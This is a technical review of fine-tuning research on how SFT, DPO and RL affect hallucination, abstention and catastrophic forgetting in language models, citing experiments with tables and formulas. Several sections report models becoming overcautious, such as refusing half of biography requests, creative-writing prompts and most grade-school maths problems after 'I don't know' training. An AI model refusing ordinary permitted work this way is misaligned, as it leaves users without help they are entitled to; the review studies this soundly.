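Later work builds on an experiment by Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* They fine-tuned PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model, on closed-book questions (ones a model must answer from memory) about simple facts, such as where a place is or who founded a company. The training and test questions didn't overlap.

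To find out what the model already knew, the researchers asked it each question with ten different sets of worked examples. For each set, they recorded the model's most likely answer and 16 randomly sampled answers. They then used these answers to sort the questions into four categories.

| Category | Most likely answer | Random samples | Share of questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | Always right | – | 24% |
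| MaybeKnown | Sometimes right | – | 23% |
| WeaklyKnown | Never right | Sometimes right | 17% |
| Unknown | Never right | Never right | 36% |

They then kept the size of the training set fixed and varied the share of Unknown examples. The model learned the Unknown examples much more slowly than the known ones. Its accuracy on new questions usually peaked after 5 to 10 passes through the data, when it had learned most of the known examples and few of the Unknown ones. Training without the Unknown examples gave nearly the same peak accuracy, so they had done almost no harm by that point. After 50 passes the model had learned all the examples, and its accuracy was lower when a larger share of them were Unknown. Early stopping helps because the model learns how to answer from the known examples before it has absorbed many of the new facts.

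A straight line describes the damage well. With $N_{\text{kn}}$ and $N_{\text{unk}}$ as the numbers of known and Unknown examples that the model had learned, out of $|D|$ in total, the best fit was

$$\text{accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,\frac{N_{\text{kn}}}{|D|} - 8.3\,\frac{N_{\text{unk}}}{|D|}$$

in percentage points. For a dataset that is half Unknown, the formula predicts that learning the Unknown half costs about 4 points. Measured accuracy fell from 43.0% at the early stopping point to 38.8% after 50 passes. The harm also reached kinds of question that were absent from the training data, so learning where unfamiliar places are could make the model worse at naming a company's founder.

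Gekhman and colleagues also tried replacing the answers to the Unknown examples with "I don't know". The model then answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right. That is about 36 right answers and 22 wrong ones per hundred questions, compared with 43 and 57 before. Extra training no longer lowered its accuracy on the questions it answered. These results come from one model and only from SFT. DPO can also introduce new facts, but Gekhman and colleagues left that for later work.

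### Where the default answer comes from

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, proposed that when a model is asked about something it doesn't know, it falls back on a "blind guess", the single distribution of answers that best fits the unfamiliar examples in its training data. Under SFT, this is the mix of answers attached to those examples.

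Researchers tested this idea by fine-tuning Llama 2 7B on multiple-choice questions. In one dataset, the answers to familiar questions were spread evenly over A, B, C and D, while the answers to unfamiliar ones were half B and half C. On familiar test questions, the model favored the correct letter. As the questions became less familiar, its predictions approached an even split between B and C.

A second experiment, on trivia questions, shows how relabelling works. One model was trained on the true answer to every question, and it gave more wrong answers as the test questions became less familiar. Another was trained to answer "I don't know" to unfamiliar questions, and it gave that answer more often as the test questions became less familiar. A control model saw just as many "I don't know" labels, but placed at random. It mixed wrong answers with "I don't know" in proportions that didn't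 depend on familiarity. In terms of the toy model of corrections, random labels only moved the threshold $b$, while labels that matched the model's ignorance also trained $a$, the model's sensitivity to the case.

Reinforcement learning gave a similar result. Kang and colleagues rewarded a right answer with +2 and a wrong one with −3. When abstaining also scored −3, guessing could never score worse than abstaining, and the model guessed on unfamiliar questions. When abstaining scored 0, answering had a positive expected score only if the chance $p$ of being right satisfied $2p - 3(1-p) > 0$, which means $p > 0.6$, and the model abstained on unfamiliar questions. The algorithm was the same both times, so the change in behaviour came from the reward.

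### Forgetting what the model knew

A learned habit of guessing doesn't explain all of Gekhman and colleagues' results. When they trained a model only on Unknown examples, its accuracy on HighlyKnown test questions fell from 95.6% at the early stopping point to 55.8% after 50 passes through the training data. A model that guesses only when it lacks the answer should still get those questions right.

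Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, interpret the effect as forgetting, in which new facts disturb how old ones are stored. They trained Qwen 2.5 1.5B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B on 8,000 HighlyKnown and 8,000 Unknown facts, and measured accuracy on held-out HighlyKnown facts. The trends were the same in all three models, and the figures below are for the smallest.

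| Training | New facts learned | Held-out known facts still right |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on known facts only | – | 95.8% |
| Standard SFT on both | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| SFT, attention layers only | 1.0% | 93.1% |
| Self-distillation on both | over 93% | 91% |

Training only the attention layers, which move information between tokens, let the model learn the question format but hardly any new facts. Self-distillation let it learn both the format and the facts. The researchers trained the model on known facts for one pass, froze a copy, and then continued with supervised fine-tuning plus a penalty on the KL divergence between the copy's outputs and the model's. This reduced the loss of old facts from about 15 points to 2. Directly penalizing changes to the weights was much less effective.

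Both remedies also worked on 15,000 examples from the Alpaca dataset. Accuracy on known facts fell 7.4 points from its peak under standard SFT, 1.7 with self-distillation and 0.9 with attention-only training. Self-distillation did slightly better than standard SFT on a test of general helpfulness, and attention-only training did slightly worse.

To find the cause of the forgetting, Kaplan and colleagues taught the model made-up facts about which country a place is in. Some places had realistic names, such as "Bergadena", and others had random identifiers. Training on a million such facts lowered accuracy on real places by up to 39 points with realistic names, but by no more than 4 with identifiers. Names of intermediate realism had intermediate effects. Accuracy fell more when the model's internal representations of the new names were more similar to those of real cities, much as refusals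 spread further to harmless prompts that more closely resembled the harmful ones.

Kaplan and colleagues take this as evidence against the guessing account, because the identifiers also made the model give answers it couldn't have known and yet did little damage. But they tested only questions that the model had answered reliably before training, so they didn't measure whether it would admit ignorance about anything else. Forgetting can explain new errors about facts the model used to know, while the default that Kang and colleagues found explains invented answers about facts it never knew. Relabelling should reduce both kinds of error, since "I don't know" contains no new fact to store.

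### Limiting the answers to what the model knows

In longer answers, a model may know some of the claims and not others, so replacing the whole answer with "I don't know" would waste the known ones. Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, compared several ways of editing such answers to fit the model's knowledge. They applied SFT to the pre-trained Qwen 3 4B with 3,468 prompts from a set of crowd-written conversations and changed only the target answers:

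- The method from *FLAME* (2024) replaces human answers to factual questions with answers that the pre-trained model wrote.
- UNIT-cut deletes claims to which the pre-trained model assigns a low probability.
- Evidence Rewrite starts from the pre-trained model's own answer and keeps the claims that Wikipedia supports.
- Recall Rewrite starts from the human answer and keeps the claims that the pre-trained model can recall. For each claim, another language model writes five questions, and the pre-trained model answers each twice. The claim stays if at least two questions get a supporting answer and no more than two get a contradicting one.

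Both rewriting methods replace the answer with a refusal when too little of it is left. Becker and colleagues then asked the trained models for 500 biographies and descriptions of 500 other entities, and checked each claim with an automatic pipeline.

| Targets for SFT | Entity claims supported | Biography claims supported | Number of supported biography claims | Biographies refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
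| Original answers | 76.6% | 36.0% | 5,061 | 4 |
| FLAME | 73.0% | 34.0% | 5,066 | 6 |
| UNIT-cut | 81.2% | 45.1% | 5,043 | 3 |
| Evidence Rewrite | 80.1% | 42.3% | 3,663 | 6 |
| Recall Rewrite | 84.2% | 56.2% | 2,561 | 252 |

FLAME didn't help, probably because the pre-trained model's own answers contain errors. Recall Rewrite had the highest share of supported claims, but the model refused to write half the biographies and gave only half as many correct claims. UNIT-cut seems better for many uses because it kept almost all the correct claims and, according to the table, removed about a third of the incorrect ones without increasing refusals.

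Becker and colleagues tested the cause by varying which factual claims they kept in the training answers. Every version used the same prompts, with 1,777 answers and 302 refusals. The model refused 214 of the 500 biography requests when the training answers kept only claims it knew, 13 when half the claims were unknown to it, and 4 when all of them were. The share of supported biography claims was 51.8%, 39.5% and 39.1%, respectively. Training on answers full of unknown claims thus seems to cancel out the effect of the refusals, which fits the blind-guess account. The number of claims per answer also varied between versions, from 12.6 to 16.5.

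Becker and colleagues used equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions to check whether the refusals were correct. The rates below for answerable questions are calculated from their reported precision and recall.

| Unanswerable questions contain | Targets | Unanswerable refused | Answerable refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| False premises | Original | 57% | 12% |
| | Recall Rewrite | 64% | 23% |
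| Invented concepts | Original | 44% | 12% |
| | Recall Rewrite | 66% | 27% |
| Invented nouns in real questions | Original | 51% | 24% |
| | Recall Rewrite | 79% | 47% |

Recall Rewrite made the model refuse more of both kinds. Overall accuracy rose by 3 to 4 points on two of the tests and fell by 2 on the other, so the model mostly just became more cautious. It also refused 30 of 541 prompts in an instruction-following test, most of them requests for creative writing, which needed little factual knowledge.

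### Preference training on the same questions

These experiments reduced guessing by changing the answers or limiting how far SFT could move the model, so a developer doesn't need comparisons to remove much of the harm. Comparisons might still work better. Cheng, Sun and colleagues came closest to a matched test in *Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?* (2024). They asked Llama 2 7B Chat each question from TriviaQA, a trivia dataset, ten times. If all ten answers were right, they used one as the target. Otherwise, they used a fixed refusal.

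SFT used the whole dataset. DPO training began with SFT on half of it and used the other half to make preference pairs. In these pairs, a right answer was preferred to a refusal on known questions, and a refusal was preferred to a wrong answer on unknown ones. The DPO training also included an SFT loss on the chosen answers, because models trained with DPO alone sometimes failed to reproduce the refusal. PPO, a reinforcement-learning method, used a reward model trained on the same kind of pairs. Each figure is a share of all the questions, and the total is the share with a right answer or a justified refusal.

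| Llama 2 7B Chat | TriviaQA: right answers | Justified refusals | Total | Natural Questions: right answers | Justified refusals | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 37.4% | 29.6% | 66.9% | 19.8% | 41.7% | 61.5% |
| SFT | 28.6% | 46.2% | 74.8% | 15.9% | 54.0% | 69.9% |
| DPO | 39.3% | 38.6% | 77.9% | 20.9% | 45.6% | 66.5% |
| PPO | 35.9% | 40.6% | 76.5% | 23.1% | 42.1% | 65.2% |

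DPO beat SFT on TriviaQA and lost to it on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries that none of the models had trained on. The DPO model refused fewer questions than the SFT model on both. That helped on TriviaQA, where the original model could answer 45% of the questions, but not on Natural Questions, where it could answer 25%.

The toy model suggests that DPO mostly moved the threshold. On TriviaQA, the SFT model refused 84% of the unknown questions and 43% of the known ones. DPO lowered the refusal rate on unknown questions to 70%. If the log-odds of refusing a known question fell by the same amount, the model would refuse 25% of the known questions and answer about 39% of all questions correctly, which is almost exactly what Cheng and colleagues measured. This rough estimate assumes that both models are equally accurate on the questions they answer. But it means that DPO's higher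 total on TriviaQA isn't good evidence that DPO made the model better at recognizing what it doesn't know.

*Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) reports a larger gap between SFT and DPO, using identical data and an 8-billion-parameter Ministral model for both. On two legal test sets, the DPO model ranked the better of two answers higher 72.7% and 91.7% of the time, compared with 60.3% and 58.3% for the SFT model. However, DPO trains models to rank pairs, and the scores don't show what either model would write.

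Preference pairs can also teach a model to guess if whoever ranks the answers favors fluency over truth. *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* (2026) reports that standard DPO raised the hallucination rate of Qwen2 7B from 18.2% to 23.8%. A version of DPO that accounts for factual correctness lowered the rate of Llama 3 8B from 29.0% to 15.4%.

*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar comparison between SFT and GRPO. Llama 3.1 8B answered 44.5% of the questions in a factual test wrongly before training and 71.1% after SFT on the true answers. GRPO raised the wrong-answer rate from 44.5% to 57.2% when abstaining was penalized as heavily as a wrong answer, but lowered it to 16.3% when abstaining scored halfway between wrong and right. With the halfway score, accuracy was 38.7%, compared with 40.1% before training.

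SFT with "I don't know" labels did less well in the same test, with 39.5% wrong and 25.8% right. It also generalized badly to grade-school maths. The original model solved 83.0% of the problems, but the model trained this way said it didn't know the answer to 91.3%. The model trained using GRPO with the neutral score for abstaining solved 84.6% and declined 2.7%. Part of this difference may arise because the demonstrations gave answers without reasoning. After Wei and colleagues used SFT on reasoning the model had written itself, some of which ended in "I don't know", it still solved 79.5% of the problems.

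## Is the damage a form of catastrophic forgetting?

In Kaplan and colleagues' experiments, training models on new facts disturbed previously learned ones. This is catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses earlier abilities while training on something new. A model might lose its judgment about when to refuse or give way for the same reason. If so, methods that reduce forgetting should also protect that judgment, and researchers know far more about reducing forgetting than about protecting judgment directly.

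An SFT step on one prompt can change the answers to others, as the overlap rule describes, and nothing in the loss corrects these changes. Many parameter settings usually fit the new data equally well, but some preserve more of the old behaviour than others. How much the model forgets depends on which one training reaches.

### A task with many right answers

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) studied this with a toy task. A small network sees a handwritten digit and has to name any digit of the same parity, so 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 are all correct for a picture of a 4. The researchers first trained the network on small samples of this task and a second task, recognizing clothing. They then trained it on parity alone and measured how much worse it became at recognizing clothing.

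Suppose that, before the second stage, the network gives each even label a probability of 0.15 for this picture and each odd label 0.05, so it is right 75% of the time. One perfect solution raises every even label to 0.2, and another always answers 0. The KL divergence from the original network is log(0.2/0.15), or 0.29, for the first solution and log(1/0.15), or 1.90, for the second. If the demonstrations label every even digit "0", SFT pushes the network towards the second solution, which is further from the original. Reinforcement learning (RL) that rewards any even label tends towards the first, because the network samples labels from its own distribution and the reward raises the probabilities of all the even labels in proportion. Shenfeld and colleagues proved that this kind of RL converges to the perfect solution closest to the original network, under conditions that neural networks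 don't fully meet.

To predict forgetting, they measured the divergence in the other direction, from the original network to the trained one, on the parity images. (Both solutions above would be infinitely far from the original by this measure because they give the odd labels zero probability, which real training never quite does.) A quadratic curve based on this divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, and the same curve fitted both SFT and RL. The size of the change in the network's weights explained only 34% to 58%, depending on how they measured it.

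They then calculated the perfect solution closest to the original network and drew SFT labels from it. The network trained on these labels forgot even less than the one trained with RL. SFT on labels from an RL-trained network matched the RL results. The SFT loss could thus produce more or less forgetting than RL, depending on the labels.

### From digits to language models

The researchers ran their main experiments on Qwen 2.5 3B, training it separately on maths problems, chemistry questions and calls to software tools. For SFT, stronger models supplied the maths and chemistry answers. For RL, they used GRPO with a reward for correct answers and no KL divergence penalty. They also trained a 7-billion-parameter robot controller to pick up a can and tested whether it could still open and close drawers.

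Shenfeld and colleagues trained dozens of models with SFT and RL, because a single run of either could have had badly chosen settings. They then compared the best trade-offs each method achieved between learning the new task and keeping earlier abilities. As performance on the new task improved, scores on earlier abilities barely changed with RL but fell substantially with SFT. The difference was clearest in maths, where even a small gain from SFT came with a large loss in earlier abilities. KL divergence on the new task explained 71% of the variation in forgetting among the language models, a weaker relationship than in the toy task but still a strong one.

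That result is convenient for developers, who can measure divergence on the new prompts without having the old data. But it is puzzling, because forgetting happens on the old prompts. Shenfeld and colleagues say they cannot explain why a larger shift on the new task should disrupt earlier knowledge.

### Contrast or source?

RL differs from SFT in two ways that could explain the gap. In RL, the model learns from its own answers, and it also learns from wrong answers by becoming less likely to produce them. Preference optimization shares the second feature but only sometimes the first. Shenfeld and colleagues separated the effects of the two features by comparing four methods on the chemistry task.

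| | Answers from the model being trained | Answers from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers only | 1–0 Reinforce: little forgetting | SFT: much forgetting |
| Right and wrong answers | GRPO: little forgetting | SimPO: much forgetting |

1–0 Reinforce samples answers from the current model, discards the wrong ones and applies an SFT step to the rest. SimPO is a preference method similar to DPO, and in this test its loss was

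$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) - 1\big)\big]$$

The chosen answers $y_w$ were the SFT demonstrations, and the rejected answers $y_l$ were wrong answers from another model. Even with these wrong answers to train against, SimPO moved the model about as far from its starting point as SFT did and caused similar forgetting. 1–0 Reinforce used no wrong answers but behaved like GRPO. The difference in forgetting therefore came from the source of the answers, not from contrasting right answers with wrong ones.

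This is the best evidence in the paper about preference optimization, but it's narrow. It covers one task and one 3-billion-parameter model, and SimPO's loss, unlike DPO's, doesn't compare the trained model with a reference copy of the original. The researchers also tried the same learning rates for SimPO as for SFT, though developers usually run preference training at much lower ones. And they didn't test preference pairs that the model had written itself (on-policy pairs). The result rules out the idea that a contrastive loss always protects a model from forgetting. It doesn't show how much a model would forget under DPO with on-policy pairs, though the KL account suggests that it would forget less than with off-policy pairs.

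### One hump or two

*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2026) reached a similar conclusion from a different starting point. SFT minimizes the forward KL divergence, from the target distribution to the model's. This heavily penalizes giving low probability to outputs the target makes likely, so the model spreads its probability to cover all of them. RL with a KL penalty minimizes the reverse divergence, from the model to the best possible policy, which penalizes putting probability where that policy has little. The model can keep this divergence low by concentrating its probability on one part of the target and giving little to the rest. RL would therefore seem to cause more forgetting.

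Chen and colleagues tested this intuition with bell curves. Their target distribution has an old hump with 75% of the probability, which stands for existing knowledge, and a new hump with 25%. They measured forgetting as lost overlap with the old hump. The intuition held when the model was a single bell curve that started on the old hump. By the time its overlap with the new hump had risen by 0.9, its overlap with the old one had fallen by 0.64 under forward KL and 0.70 under reverse KL.

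The order reversed when the model had two humps, one near the old target and a spare one some distance from the new target. Under forward KL, the training samples came from the new target. The spare hump stretched towards them, and probability then shifted away from the old hump, which lost 0.12 of its overlap. A lower learning rate avoided this loss, but the model then failed to learn the new target. Under reverse KL, the samples came from the model, and the spare hump moved to the new target while the old one stayed almost unchanged. Chen and colleagues argue that a language model is more like the version with two humps because it can already do many things. When they moved the new target further away, reverse KL began to damage the old hump too.

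Their experiments with real models used three new tasks: following precise instructions (IFEval), general-knowledge questions (MMLU) and a number puzzle called Countdown. The SFT answers came from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. They measured forgetting as the average drop on the tasks the model wasn't training on, including mathematics and two safety tests, so a negative number means the model improved.

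| Model | New task | SFT: gain | SFT: drop elsewhere | GRPO: gain | GRPO: drop elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | IFEval | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| | MMLU | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| | Countdown | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | IFEval | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| | MMLU | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| | Countdown | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

The KL penalty in GRPO wasn't responsible for the low forgetting, since removing it made little difference except for Llama models trained on IFEval. REINFORCE, an older method that doesn't score each answer relative to others for the same prompt, also caused little forgetting, though models usually learned less with it than with GRPO.

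How recently the model wrote its training answers affects how much it forgets. SFT on correct answers from the original model still caused severe forgetting, even though these answers were on-policy when training began. But when Chen and colleagues collected fresh answers at the start of every pass through the data, the model matched or beat ordinary SFT on the new task with little or no forgetting. Developers could therefore get much of the benefit without sampling at every step. The improvement on grade-school maths mentioned earlier, which followed SFT on self-written solutions, doesn't show that one batch of such solutions protects other abilities.

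KL divergence predicted forgetting less well in these experiments, with a correlation of only 0.52 across the smaller models in each family. Qwen 2.5 1.5B lost 14.0 points on other tasks after SFT on its own MMLU answers, with a divergence of 3.0. After SFT on the larger model's IFEval answers, it lost only 6.2 points, with a divergence of 47.8. Chen and colleagues estimated each divergence from 100 examples, so some of the mismatch may be noise, but such a large gap suggests that the same divergence does more harm on some tasks than on others. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) also reports that KL divergence doesn't fully predict forgetting. In that study, RL preserved more of Qwen 2.5 3B's internal circuits than SFT did, but the model learned the new science task more slowly.

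### The reward-variance explanation

Lai, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training*, offer a different explanation for RL's advantage. They trained Qwen2.5-VL 7B, which handles images and text, on seven question-answering tasks in turn. By the end, accuracy had fallen from each task's best earlier score by an average of 10.4 points with SFT and 2.3 points with GRPO. SFT also lowered the model's score on MMMU, a test of general knowledge with images, from 52.1% to 40.1%, while GRPO raised it to 54.2%. Removing GRPO's KL penalty barely changed its final accuracy on the seven tasks but made training unstable.

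Lai and colleagues measure the risk of an update by how strongly it moves the parameters that matter most for earlier tasks. With some simplifying assumptions, they derive

$$\text{risk of an RL update} \approx \text{Var}(r) \times \text{risk of an SFT update}$$

where $\text{Var}(r)$ is the variance of the reward across the model's answers to a prompt. If the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the model is right with probability $p$, the variance is $p(1-p)$. This is never more than a quarter, so the RL update is always the safer one. It disappears when the model is always right or always wrong, and it is largest when the model is right half the time. Lai and colleagues' own commentary has this the wrong way round, since they write that high variance dampens the update and low variance makes it more aggressive.

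*RL's Razor* treats this as a theory about negative examples and rejects it because 1–0 Reinforce, which uses none, caused little forgetting. The derivation is about variance, but the same experiment is evidence against that explanation too. 1–0 Reinforce doesn't shrink its updates on prompts the model always answers correctly, so it should have caused more forgetting than GRPO if the shrinking were essential to limiting forgetting. REINFORCE's results also suggest that the shrinking isn't essential, though the variance effect may still contribute.

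Lai and colleagues' comparison also has a weakness, because they used a learning rate ten times higher for SFT than for RL, and the model sometimes learned much more from SFT. On questions about medical images, for example, it scored 62.2% after SFT and 41.3% after GRPO. Some of the extra forgetting under SFT may result from this extra learning.

Nor does RL always prevent forgetting. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, point out that the datasets in Lai and colleagues' test were two to seven years older than the model, which may have seen similar material in pre-training. They assembled newer tasks, such as navigation and financial charts, and found that standard RL caused catastrophic forgetting on them. They also proved a bound on the loss of performance on an old task:

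$$|\text{change in average reward}| \le B\,\sqrt{\tfrac{H}{2}\,\bar{D}_{\text{KL}}}$$

Here $B$ is the range of possible rewards, $H$ is the maximum length of an answer and $\bar{D}_{\text{KL}}$ is the average divergence per token, measured on the old task's prompts. Divergence on the new prompts is a good substitute only if the two kinds of prompt are similar, which may be why it predicted forgetting well in some experiments and poorly in others.

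### Gentler supervised fine-tuning

If forgetting depends on how far the model moves, a developer could also reduce it by taking smaller steps. In *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026) argue that much of the damage blamed on SFT comes from choosing training settings only for performance on the new task. They reran the case with the worst SFT forgetting in *Retaining by Doing*, Llama 3.1 8B trained on MMLU. With a different learning rate and batch size, SFT improved more on the new task than in the original run, matched GRPO on that task and caused essentially no forgetting.

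A smaller batch helps because the model takes more steps for the same amount of data, so each step can be smaller. When Qwen 2.5 7B was trained to use tools, a run with a lower learning rate and a smaller batch scored 1.03 points lower on the new task than the best run, but kept 9.27 points more of the model's earlier abilities.

They also compared SFT with self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT), an on-policy method that uses the same demonstrations. In SDFT, the model writes an answer, and each token is guided by a slowly updated copy of the model that is given the demonstration. They chose settings for each method based on the sum of the gain on the new task and the change in earlier abilities.

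| New task for Qwen 2.5 7B | SFT: gain | SFT: earlier abilities lost | SDFT: gain | SDFT: earlier abilities lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 34.6 | 1.4 | 37.0 | 3.2 |
| Tool use | 28.5 | 2.7 | 28.5 | 2.1 |
| US bar exam | 23.3 | 9.9 | 26.7 | 5.4 |

Well-chosen SFT was about as good as the on-policy method, SDFT, on the first two tasks, but clearly worse on the bar exam. SDFT also tolerated a wider range of learning rates, which helps developers who can't test every old ability. Neither the training loss nor the amount the weights changed predicted which runs would go wrong.

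These results conflict with *RL's Razor*, which reports that SFT could reach high accuracy on the same chemistry questions only with substantial forgetting, including at 7 billion parameters. Learning rates may explain the conflict, since Shenfeld and colleagues tested none below $10^{-5}$ for SFT in their language models. The KL account could still be right, because small steps may keep the model close to its starting point, but the claim that a model has to learn from its own answers to avoid forgetting looks much weaker.

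Gentle settings seem to work less well when the model has to learn something quite unfamiliar. In *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates*, Prashant, Zhu and colleagues (2026) proved an upper limit on how much forgetting one training step can cause. Its main term is proportional to $\eta\sqrt{\mathcal{L}}$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\mathcal{L}$ is the current training loss. With a constant learning rate, this term is four times as large at a loss of 4 as at a loss of 0.25, so the risk of forgetting is highest in the first steps on unfamiliar material. Their method, FINCH, lowers the learning rate when the loss is high and raises it as the loss falls.

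They tested it by teaching models facts about 200 invented authors. The table also includes LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the original weights and trains small additional matrices. Earlier work found that LoRA reduces forgetting but also limits learning.

| Training | Qwen3 4B: new facts | Qwen3 4B: general abilities | Llama 3 8B: new facts | Llama 3 8B: general abilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
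| None | 53.5% | – | 52.8% | – |
| SFT | 83.5% | −9.6 | 83.3% | −9.0 |
| SFT, small learning rate | 65.8% | −1.5 | 69.5% | −1.4 |
| LoRA | 82.3% | −7.4 | 82.0% | −5.3 |
| FINCH | 83.3% | +0.1 | 84.3% | −1.2 |

A small learning rate prevented most of the forgetting, but also prevented roughly half of the learning. LoRA learned nearly as much as full SFT but gave only modest protection against forgetting. FINCH avoided the trade-off almost completely while still using off-policy demonstrations and the ordinary SFT loss.

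Severe forgetting is still common in current experiments. *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that SFT lowered general abilities by 33.2 points on average. Some prompts need both old and new abilities. For example, a model told to answer a maths problem only in lowercase letters will fail if it has forgotten how to follow the formatting instruction, even if its maths is right.

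### Larger models and old data

Older studies suggested that larger models forget less, but recent comparisons offer little support for this within the range of sizes they cover. Shenfeld and colleagues applied SFT to Qwen 2.5 models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters. The larger models started with better general abilities but had to give up about as much of them as the smaller models did to learn chemistry. In *Retaining by Doing*, the larger model of each family forgot more than the smaller one in four of six comparisons, even though the researchers used a much lower learning rate for it. Joshi and colleagues found that a model with 14 billion parameters forgot catastrophically under some settings but not others. None of these studies covers models as large as the leading commercial ones.

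The distance between the new data and the pre-training data appears to matter more. *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection* (2025) reports that models forget most when this distance is large, and that these cases also gain most from replay, which means mixing some of the pre-training data into the new data. Replay can also improve results on the new task, because it makes the model less likely to memorize a small dataset.

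Developers who control pre-training can reduce in advance how much fine-tuning has to change the model. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) describes models whose pre-training data included a small share of specialist material. These models began fine-tuning with a lower loss on the specialist subject, needed less adjustment and forgot less general knowledge. Most developers start from a model that someone else trained, so they can't do this and don't have the original data for replay.

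### From skills to judgments

Almost all of these benchmarks test skills such as maths, coding and general knowledge. Chen and colleagues and Joshi and colleagues each included two safety tests, one of whether a model refuses harmful prompts and one of whether it resists attempts to get around its refusals. Joshi and colleagues found that most of the forgetting occurred on tests that required a written answer, including these two, while multiple-choice scores stayed fairly stable. So aggressive SFT on chemistry or law can weaken refusals even when the training data doesn't cover them. But neither paper reports whether the models also refused harmless requests more often, and neither tested how they responded to a user's correction.

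Prashant and colleagues measured confidence more directly. They asked Qwen3 4B how sure it was of its answers to TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, and calculated the Brier score, the average squared gap between stated confidence and correctness. SFT on the invented authors made the Brier score 14.7 points worse and lowered accuracy by 13.9 points. LoRA did no better on either measure. FINCH preserved general abilities and accuracy fell by only 2.6 points, but the Brier score was still 9.1 points worse. The small drop in accuracy probably explains less than a third of that change. A good score on a forgetting benchmark is therefore weak evidence that a model's judgments are intact.

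Forgetting also can't easily explain the damage from one-sided data. In Pi and colleagues' experiments, SFT reduced Qwen2-VL's score on questions without a user opinion by 5%, but cut the rate at which the model accepted valid corrections by more than 80%. A general loss of ability would be unlikely to affect one behavior so much more than the other, or to shift the model so consistently toward the behavior in its training examples.

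The toy model of user corrections shows why on-policy training might not help in such a case. The parity network had many right solutions, and RL favored the closest. But if every training prompt contains a wrong correction and the model can only accept or reject it, there is only one right response. Any method that teaches this response equally well must lower $b$ by the same amount, whoever wrote the training answers, so the model becomes equally reluctant to accept right corrections. The KL divergence on the training prompts is also the same. Real replies can vary in wording, which gives RL some room to preserve other behaviour, but training still rewards resisting the correction.

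Xue and colleagues' refusal experiments fit this distinction well. RL kept refusals from spreading to maths problems and database queries, as the research on forgetting would predict, but it did little better than SFT on the harmless requests that most resembled harmful ones.

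## What does a rejected answer add to a demonstration?

In the chemistry experiment by Shenfeld and colleagues, training against wrong answers did not reduce forgetting. A rejected answer can still change what a model learns from the chosen one. Training on a demonstration moves the model's answers towards the demonstration's quality, so it helps only if the demonstration is better than what the model would have written. A model trained on a pair of answers mostly learns the difference between them, which can be useful even if the model already writes better answers than both.

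The gradient of the DPO loss shows why. For one pair, a training step moves the parameters in the direction

$$\beta\,w\,\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big]$$

where $w$ is the weight between 0 and 1 that shrinks as the gap between the answers grows. The first term alone would be an SFT step on the chosen answer, scaled by $\beta w$. The second subtracts what an SFT step on the rejected answer would have taught. If both answers open with the same sentence, the contributions of its tokens cancel exactly. If they share a clumsy style or a misconception but word it differently, the contributions cancel only roughly.

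### Weak answers for a stronger model

In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) tested this with answers that should have made a model worse. They started from UltraFeedback, a public set of preference pairs, and removed every answer from a model that scored above 1100 on Chatbot Arena, where people vote on anonymous models' answers. Llama 3.2 3B scored 1103, so even the chosen answers came from models rated below it. They then trained two Llama models, either with SFT on the chosen answers or with DPO on the pairs. The results are averages over eight tests of knowledge, maths, reasoning, coding, truthfulness and following instructions.

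| Training | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8 | 63.9 |
| SFT on the chosen answers | 54.0 | 56.1 |
| DPO on the pairs | 59.0 | 64.5 |

The 8-billion-parameter model's score for following precise instructions fell from 78.2 to 59.9 after SFT and rose to 81.1 after DPO. The average gains from DPO were small, but training on the same chosen answers as demonstrations had made the model considerably worse.

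Some of that damage may come from the training settings, since the lowest learning rate Geng and colleagues tried for SFT was higher than their highest for DPO. *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* (2026) describes a similar comparison with identical settings for both methods. The chosen answers came from a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and the rejected answers from a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. SFT on the chosen answers still made two 8-billion-parameter models worse, while preference training on the pairs improved them.

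The delta learning hypothesis is that preference training on some pairs raises a model above the quality of the chosen answer, even though that answer is no better than what the model can already write. SFT on the chosen answer alone would therefore hurt the model or at best not help.

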